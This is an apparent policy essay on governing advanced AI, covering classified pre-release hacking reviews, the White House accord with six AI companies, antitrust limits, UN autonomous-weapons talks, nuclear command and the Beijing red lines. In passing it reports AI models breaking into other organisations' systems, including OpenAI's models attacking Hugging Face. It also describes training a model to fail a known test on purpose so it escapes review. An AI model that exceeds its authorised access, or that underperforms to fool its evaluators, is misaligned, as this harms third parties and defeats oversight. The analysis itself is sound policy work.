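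Compute is a much worse guide to danger than key length is to secrecy. De Mooy gives three reasons: developers can structure their training to stay under a limit, algorithms become more efficient, and work that takes little compute after the main training run can change what a model is able to do. More efficient algorithms make any fixed limit less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model with the same abilities as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is under both limits.

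A compute threshold can also cover harmless models, since an enormous weather model might exceed 10²⁶ operations and be unable to hack anything. And compute doesn't reflect safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same compute figure, although Anthropic considered only Fable 5 fit for the general public.

| Trigger | When the company knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key length | At the design stage | Takes no account of who will use the product |
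| Chip performance | At the design stage | Many slower chips can do the work of a fast one |
| Training compute | Before training starts | Misses efficient models and catches harmless ones |
| Classified hacking benchmark | After the government tests the model and shares the result | Outsiders cannot check it |

De Mooy would use compute, or a published list of hacking abilities, only to screen models for review. Classified tests would then determine which ones are dangerous. Suppose that 30 models a year pass a public compute screen and the secret tests find that three are dangerous. The developers of the other 27 lose some time, but all 30 developers knew from the start that they would face a review. The agencies could set the compute threshold low to catch more of the efficient models, but they would then have to test more harmless ones. They would still need a way to detect models that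 became dangerous after training, so De Mooy wants the screen to cover later changes as well.

### How much needs to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves classified. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order but accepts that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. Publishing a test built on unpatched flaws would be even worse, because it would reveal those flaws to attackers.

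Developers could also train their models to score low on a published test and so avoid a review. Suppose the test has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 50, and a model can solve 60. A developer that had seen the tasks could train the model to fail 20 of those 60. The model would then score 40 and escape the designation, but it would be just as good at all other hacking.

These arguments apply to the tasks, and perhaps to the pass mark, but they are weak grounds for keeping the rest secret. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the government reviews models able to break into a browser without human help, that a review lasts at most 30 days, or that a hospital network may apply to be a partner. The companies under review already know some of this, so the secrecy mainly affects their smaller competitors, customers and the public. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that because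 the criteria are classified, they never go through the public comment that federal standards usually get.

An outside body could check the tests while keeping them secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the benchmark. These centres have secure facilities, already work with the agencies involved and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

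### Five questions

De Mooy concedes that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some of the technical detail should be classified. She then asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the process.

| Question | What outsiders know | What De Mooy proposes |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | It is closed, "state-of-the-art" and a security risk | Publish the types of capability, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA director decides |
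| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before partners get the model; nothing on extensions or expiry | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Roughly 100 organisations had it by August | Published criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order offers no appeal | Written reasons, with narrow redactions, and appeal to another authority |
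| What will the public learn, and when? | No commitment to publish anything | Yearly statistics, unclassified reports to Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

The last proposal has the fewest drawbacks, because a yearly table of how many models the NSA reviewed, for how long and with what outcome would reveal nothing about the agency's tests. De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of five outcomes, ranging from permission to proceed to restriction under a named law, with written reasons. Under that system, GPT-5.6 would have counted as a "limited deployment", and OpenAI's customers could have read the reasons for the decision.

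Her first demand, that developers be able to predict before a training run ends whether they will face a review, is harder to meet. Nobody can reliably predict how well an unfinished model will hack. Compute is predictable, but she rejects it as a measure of danger. A public screen solves only part of the problem, because developers would know that the tests are coming but not how they will turn out.

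Officials say they grant no permission, so formally there is no decision to appeal. A right of appeal would be useful only if a designation affects releases in practice, as the GPT-5.6 episode suggests. To offer that right, the administration would have to admit that designations have this effect.

Release by default is the proposal most open to challenge on safety grounds. If testers find something alarming on day 29 but cannot yet prove it, the model is still released on day 31. This puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out a danger. De Mooy answers that officials could still hold a model back under a defined legal authority. Executive Order 14409 does not provide that authority, and the export rules that the Commerce Department used on Fable 5 were not written for this purpose. The Congressional Research Service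 suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing by law.

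## The White House accord with six AI companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one of signatures. The accord is a voluntary promise by the companies and, unlike the framework for classified reviews, is public. The signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Despite its title, the accord covers AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order, signed the same day, that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage.

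The accord followed a series of incidents at the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The midterm elections were five weeks away. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI.

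Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### The four layers

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, reproduces the full text. The signers say they believe each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

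1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work.
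4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Several layers of oversight are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If the controls, the internal team and the auditor each caught 80% of failures independently, only 8 in 1,000 would get past all three. In practice, the team and the auditor would probably both rely on the developer's logs, so a failure that leaves no trace there could get past everyone. The board committee can act only on problems it hears about. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI already had such a committee when its models attacked Hugging Face, and that the committee either did not hear of the problems in time or failed to act.

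The accord also gives auditors a narrow task. They assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer sets its monitor to check 1% of an agent's sessions, the auditor only has to confirm that the monitor checks 1%, even if that is far too low. Financial auditors compare a company's books with accounting standards that the company did not write, but AI has no equivalent standards yet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Wheeler (2026) objects more broadly, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

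### Does the accord contain a red line?

The accord has no capability threshold, no risk threshold and no commitment to stop, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised less in it than in their Seoul commitments. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, pointed out that it also omits "pacing the frontier", the slower development that several signers had supported two weeks earlier.

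The clause on hacking comes closest to a behaviour red line. It contains a prohibition but lacks the other elements a red line needs, starting with a definition of "unintended". For example, a company might ask an AI agent to test its network for weaknesses, and the agent might follow a connection into a supplier's server. If the user wanted a thorough test, the developer never thought about suppliers, and the supplier never agreed to the access, the three could disagree about whether it was "unintended". "Unauthorised", the term in US computer crime law, would have been better because the main question would then be whether the system's owner gave permission.

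### The standard for foreign-investment agreements

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official finds promising ideas in the accord but nothing that legally compels a signer to change its behaviour or alters its commercial incentives. The official judges the accord by the legal standard for conditions that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can make companies accept when it reviews foreign investments for security risks. Those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official's team negotiated agreements that contained them.

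The accord does badly on this standard clause by clause, though not equally badly throughout:

| Clause | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable and enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Depends on the controls, since "robust" has no definition | Only from inside the company | The company monitors itself, with no penalty |
| Internal team | Only if it can delay a release, which the accord does not mention | Outsiders could confirm that it exists, but not that anyone listens to it | As above |
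| Outside auditor | Potentially, if given enough access and a standard to apply | Yes, if the company names the auditor | The auditor has no duty to tell the government or the public |
| Board committee | Only if directors understand the reports and act on them | Membership is easy to check, decisions are not | Depends on the board |
| Regular meetings | Depends on the standards they produce | Yes, if the companies disclose them | No minimum frequency and no penalty |

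The auditor clause would be the easiest to fix. A CFIUS-style version might require each company to hire a government-approved auditor, have the auditor send every report to a named agency within ten days, and suspend any model whose controls fail. Zuckerberg told reporters that auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Representative Ro Khanna would rather have them report to a federal agency (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

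The wording is also weak. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. Nobody could prove this false, because a company that never hires an auditor can still sincerely believe that it should. The former official says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement. The signers use "will" about their own conduct only once, when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They might keep that promise by meeting once a year, even if they agreed on nothing.

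This reading is a little too harsh because it overlooks the accord's last sentence, in which the signers say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", meaning the controls and audits. A company that refused to hire an auditor would be breaking a public commitment. That could have legal consequences, since the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices, and SB 53 has its own ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the accord set no dates, so a company without an auditor in November could have said that it was still committed to finding one.

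### The case for self-policing

Trump said the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026) quotes him saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

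Sacks also argues that existing law already punishes negligent companies, according to The News International. On this view, developers have good reason to control their models because they will have to pay for the damage if they don't, and they know better than any regulator how to prevent it. Critics reply that the law acts only after the harm. This is a serious problem for a pandemic, but less so for a break-in at another company, where the victim can sue and the developer can pay. In its leaked share prospectus, which Basu describes, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The threat of a lawsuit deters least where the potential harm is greatest, because a company worth $2 trillion cannot pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

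A more practical defence of the accord is that the companies might keep to it. Mowshowitz laughs at the phrase "morally binding" but expects them to follow the provisions, because they are simple and obviously worthwhile. He also notes that Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, although they had opposed SAFA, a planned standards group led by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, see little in the accord beyond existing commitments. That is probably right for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to use independent evaluators.

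The accord also marks a change in the administration's attitude to outside evaluation, which the president has now endorsed. Officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development (Eastland). It is unclear whether officials will accept the evaluators whom companies choose.

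Amodei called the accord "a start", and according to the text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the lunch, said "a little oversight" through transparency and external audits would be appropriate.

### Antitrust limits on joint promises

Unlike a company's own policy, a promise that six competitors make together raises an antitrust problem. US law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering their benefits. They are more lenient about shared technical standards, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition.

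A common test for hacking ability is therefore fairly safe under antitrust law. A pact to withhold every model that fails the test is riskier, because the companies would be agreeing not to sell something. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap work would endanger the public. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

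In mid-September Amodei called for slower AI development until safeguards caught up, and proposed regulation as the best way to achieve it. Nautilus reports that Altman agreed publicly and Musk posted "Dario is right". On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

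The claim looks difficult to prove. Executives who praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and US law generally protects companies that ask the government to regulate them. But a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times the loss. If ten million subscribers each proved a loss of $20, the companies would owe $600 million, a large enough risk to make their lawyers cautious about further joint statements.

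Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. He is right about much of this work, since a company can hire an auditor, improve its monitoring or hold back its own model without consulting a competitor. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the lawsuit. Amodei's request makes more sense for joint limits on the pace of development, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to competitors that don't.

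Mowshowitz considers the promise to meet regularly the most important line in the accord, because it is "close to an antitrust waiver" in practice. The Justice Department could in theory still sue, but it would be strange for the administration to punish companies for meetings the president had endorsed. This is a good argument about federal enforcement, but it applies much less to state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who can bring antitrust cases without the White House's approval. Private plaintiffs filed the September suit. The accord also gives political cover to talks about standards, which were already the safer kind of cooperation.

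Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). With guidance, an agency tells companies in advance what it does not plan to challenge. The Justice Department already does this in letters about specific proposals, though private plaintiffs can still sue. An exemption would protect companies better, but it could also protect agreements that have little to do with safety. In 1980 a maker of steel conduit, the piping that holds electrical wires, packed a standards meeting with its own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of the US electrical code, and it later lost an antitrust case over this in the Supreme Court. Six leading AI companies could similarly write a safety standard that only they can afford to meet.

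A law that set the limit directly would avoid most of this, because companies that each obey the same statute have not conspired, even if they all withhold the same kind of model.

### The December deadlines

Nine weeks after the signing, on 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. The meeting produced official deadlines for four central goals, according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's wording.

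| Deadline | What the companies agreed to | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | A new team and a signed contract, with no audit yet |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | A published plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for those controls | Standards that each company writes for itself |
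| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance | An attempt to hold the meeting |

The accord's dates are an improvement. On 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline that the White House announced. Hiring auditors, the commitment in the headline of Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, is the easiest part of the accord for outsiders to check.

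However, the order of the deadlines is odd. The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so a committee that meets in late January could have very little to review.

The wording on hacking also changed, from access to technical systems in "unintended" ways in the September text to "unexpected" ways in the December statement. Read literally, the new wording would not cover a case where a developer expects a model to access other people's systems, because earlier models did, but does not intend it to.

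By early December, the meetings at which the companies promised to establish common standards had produced none. The closest thing to a shared standard, the jailbreak rating scale published in November, came from a separate industry body. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-member board to police AI safety, but according to Hindustan Times he did not name any members or explain how it would work.

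## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Governments also try to set red lines for one another's armed forces. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, have proved much harder to agree on. Diplomats have discussed them at the UN since 2014 but did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026.

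### From a 2013 report to the 2026 decision

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that the UN talks grew out of a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, who asked whether autonomous weapons might unlawfully target civilians. Later that year the subject moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three rounds of informal meetings between 2014 and 2016. The treaty's members then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

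The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to prevent negotiations on a treaty. Supporters of a treaty therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024, 166 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. But the margin overstates support for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that the resolution did not order negotiations, because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them.

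In September 2026 the expert group agreed by consensus on a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible agreement, including a definition, some prohibitions and a requirement for human control. The CCW's members met in November to decide what to do with them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members negotiate rules. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then suggested spending five years on optional guidelines. Members reached a compromise at 4:30 on the Saturday morning.

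Under that compromise, the experts have two years to "elaborate" an agreement. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the agreement should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Consensus still applies, so a single government can block whatever the experts produce in 2028.

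### What the main governments want

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that these weapons could reduce harm in war and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If each state sets its own standard, violations will be hard to establish.

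The United States also considers existing law sufficient but has been more willing to discuss details. At the same meeting it praised the new definition and asked for more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

China's position is harder to classify. It welcomed the experts' report and supports further rules, but did not call for a treaty at that meeting. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined as those that are lethal, act without human involvement throughout a mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can learn beyond what their makers expect. Few armies would want a weapon with all of these features, so they would lose little by giving it up.

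States that want a treaty generally favour one that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would ban unpredictable systems and any that target people.

The main argument against new rules is that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. Supporters of new rules reply that these laws assume a person is making the judgement, and they also make a moral argument. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told KPBS that letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Unlike Anthropic's argument from reliability, hers would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, so it supports a red line in the strict sense.

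### A drone that picks its own target

In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three Ukrainian civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* cites New York Times reporting that operators programmed the drone to fly to the area and its onboard AI then reportedly chose what to attack.

The UN experts' draft definition would cover a drone with both a manual and an autonomous mode. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their December 2025 draft, describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if the operator set the target parameters. In September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that a system's capability matters, not its intended purpose, according to a United Nations transcript.

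The experts also argued over an exception for weapons aimed at targets people have already picked. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean campaigner who attended, describes a dispute over whether to write "specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Pakistan feared that the first wording would exempt a drone hunting for anyone who matched a data profile, such as people in khaki carrying long objects. It lost the argument over wording, but the chair, In den Bosch, put on record that the personnel themselves must have determined the group, such as a particular formation. The definition still covers a system that chooses targets from a category. This answers much of Pakistan's concern if later negotiators accept the chair's reading.

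A weapon that meets the definition is not automatically banned. Its legality depends partly on how much human control the rules require, and governments disagree about how to word that requirement. Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Suppose an operator marks a square on a map, two kilometres on each side, and tells a drone to attack armoured vehicles inside it. The drone finds one and strikes it without further approval from the operator. The table applies both phrases to this mission and some variations.

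| Mission | Is there meaningful human control? | Is there an appropriate level of human judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches live video and approves each target | Yes, if there is time to judge | Yes, if there is time to judge |
| The drone chooses armoured vehicles for 20 minutes where no civilians remain, and the operator can recall it | No, if a human must choose each target; yes, if limits and recall are enough | Probably, if the commander checked the area and knows how the software performs |
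| Same mission, but jamming prevents a recall | More doubtful | Possibly, if the commander expected the jamming |
| The drone hunts people who look like fighters in a town for six hours | No | Hard to defend, but the phrase sets no limit that the mission clearly breaks |

The biggest difference between "appropriate" human judgment and "meaningful" human control is timing. Judgment can take place entirely before launch, while "control" suggests that someone can still affect the attack after launch. But "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate", and supporters of "meaningful human control" disagree about the second mission.

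Neither phrase can be applied to the drone alone, because the risk also depends on where it flies. Suppose its software recognises 95% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. If the square contains 10 armoured and 20 civilian vehicles, the drone will on average flag 9.5 armoured vehicles and 0.2 civilian ones, so about 2% of the vehicles it flags are civilian. If the square contains 2,000 civilian vehicles instead, the same drone with the same orders will on average flag 20 of them, and about 68% of the vehicles it flags are civilian. An operator who doesn't know what is in the square therefore has little useful control.

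The experts' 2025 draft came closer to a testable rule. It told states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, ensure they could deactivate the weapon in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. An investigator could check each of these against a mission plan. However, the draft set no maximum area or duration, so a state could claim to comply by limiting a weapon to six hours over a town.

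The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends a stricter rule on targets, which would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Unlike a tank, a bus can switch between military and civilian use, so it may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but not after it goes back to carrying civilians.

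### What the experts cut

The final text omitted the ICRC's rule and several parts of the earlier draft. France told the September meeting that the text lacked limits on a system changing its own mission. According to OhmyNews, the text also lost requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Earlier, In den Bosch had removed a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)).

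The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted to reorder "human judgement and control" as "control and human judgement". Egypt objected that a state could then claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. China and others also preferred the original order. The American version was adopted, but Ireland and Norway secured a sentence requiring humans to judge what measures the law demands and to carry them out. Turkey then stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control over a weapon.

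The talks also leave out systems that recommend targets to people. Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?* quotes the analyst Jean-Marc Rickli, who said US forces had engaged up to 1,000 targets a day in Iran with the help of AI. At that rate, ten officers sharing the approvals over a 12-hour day could spend about seven minutes on each target. A human makes the final decision in such a system, but may exercise less judgement than the operator who sent a drone to search an empty field.

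### The uncertain status of the US directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." It does not require a human to approve each attack, and US officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding.

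It is less clear how much the phrase matters now. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on adopting AI "apparently removed" the requirement. An AFP report in Arab News still gave the requirement as the American position in November. The word "apparently" is a reason for caution, and a memo that promotes faster adoption does not necessarily repeal a directive. But the directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

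### What Biden and Xi agreed

Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. Their statement was not legally binding and covered only the United States and China. Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than China, was not part of it.

The statement does not define "human control" or specify when the "decision" begins. A president who approves a launch is formally in control, even if an AI system detected the attack, estimated its size, ranked the responses and left the president five minutes to choose one. Suppose an AI warning system checks its sensors once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system would raise a false alarm about every two years. A leader who always trusted it would eventually start a nuclear war without breaking the rule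 that a human must decide.

The most famous nuclear false alarm shows how much the statement leaves out. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had no authority to launch missiles, so replacing him with an AI system would arguably comply with what Biden and Xi agreed.

Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the principle an important point of agreement, but also sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Such integration is compatible with the principle because the statement restricts only the final decision.

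### The proposals by Sisson and Jiang

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed filling some of these gaps. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

Both were concerned about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, the networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. If an AI agent broke into one, the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the intrusion or the agent had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been hijacked. Such a scenario is easier to imagine since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

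Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed:

- explicit bans on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own
- protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare
- a shared definition of "meaningful human control"
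- a military hotline for AI incidents

A shared definition would stop the two governments from using the same words for different amounts of autonomy. For a cyberattack, they could specify that a named officer must approve each target network and that an agent must stop if it reaches any other network. This rule would be a much clearer red line than the 2024 statement, though it would still be hard to prove who had approved what.

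Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University and other experts doubt that the existing military hotline is much use, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman explains that Chinese officials will not communicate until the top leadership has agreed a response, which may take days. An exchange between automated cyber systems could be over by then. The two sides could partly solve this by authorising duty officers in advance to send a short message, such as "not authorised, investigating". But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so the other side would need some evidence, such as logs or a visible shutdown of the system responsible.

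Sisson and Jiang published their proposals before planned government talks on AI and a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi expected in Washington on 24 September. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they were published. Trump had warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for keeping technology from it.

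### Why the nuclear line was easier

Both leaders gave up little by agreeing to the nuclear principle. No president wants a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and each had good reason to follow the principle even if the other did not. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are useful in battle. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that chooses its own target can carry on. An army that gives up this ability may lose drones to jamming while its enemy's drones keep working.

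The number of countries also mattered, since Biden and Xi needed only each other's consent, while the CCW needs agreement from every participating member. Nuclear weapons are also expensive and tightly held. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups could buy or even build some autonomous weapons, so an agreement among governments would not cover everyone who might use them.

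The contrast is smaller than it first appears, because in September 2026 the CCW's members, including Russia and the United States, also agreed on a non-binding text that calls for human control. That text is far more detailed than the Biden–Xi statement. The talks stalled when states tried to turn the principle into binding law, which Biden and Xi never attempted. Biden and Xi might have had similar trouble if they had tried to define how far an AI system may go in filtering warnings or recommending a launch.

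### Could anyone check?

Nobody outside the two governments can verify the nuclear principle. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit bases and count warheads on missiles. They could not count AI software in this way, and neither government is likely to let a rival examine the systems that protect its nuclear forces. Even if one did, engineers could install different software after the inspectors left.

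The governments could still describe to each other the steps between a warning and a launch, let observers watch an exercise, or demonstrate a physical key that a person must turn. The key would show that humans can be part of the process, but not that every route to a launch requires a human. For now, each side has to rely on intelligence and on its rival's interest in keeping control of its own weapons.

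Autonomous weapons leave more evidence because armies use them, and investigators can examine the wreckage. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had a computer chip suited to running AI and no equipment for remote piloting, which is good evidence that no human chose the target at the last moment. The evidence would be weaker if the drone had also carried a radio, because a pilot might have used it. Investigators would then need the drone's records, which its owner could withhold. The deleted wording on traceability would have called for weapons whose decisions someone could reconstruct afterwards, though it would not have bound any state.

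Inspections before a war would be harder, since a software update can turn a piloted drone into one that selects targets. The chair's definition helps a little, because an inspector would have to show only what a drone can do, not how its owner plans to use it. But a state could store the autonomous software separately and install it when fighting starts.

If the CCW fails again in 2028, some countries may write a treaty elsewhere, as countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. In den Bosch raised this possibility in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* in The Straits Times. Such a treaty wouldn't need Russian or American consent, so it could ban weapons that target people and define human control more precisely. But the states most active in developing these weapons would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with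 the landmine treaty. Members may also leave when they feel threatened, and several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russia.

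## The campaign for an international agreement on red lines

In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about catastrophic risks, and proposed five red lines that no AI system should cross. In September 2025, a much larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, governments had signed several joint statements on advanced AI, but none prohibited a specific use or ability.

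### Five lines from Beijing

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the five lines, which the scientists called non-exhaustive.

| Red line | No AI system should | Undefined term |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | "Improve" |
| Power-seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | "Unduly" |
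| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | "Substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "Serious" |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines | "Consistently" |

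The deception line protects the other four, because a model that can do badly on purpose could hide that it had crossed them. The scientists also put the burden of proof on developers and asked them to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Three of the lines are very strict because they restrict what a system is able to do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite rating it Critical for hacking. A model at that level can very probably carry out a costly attack on its own. On a plain reading, then, GPT-6 Astra crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, whatever safeguards OpenAI had added, and the scientists had no power to do anything about it.

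### The Global Call

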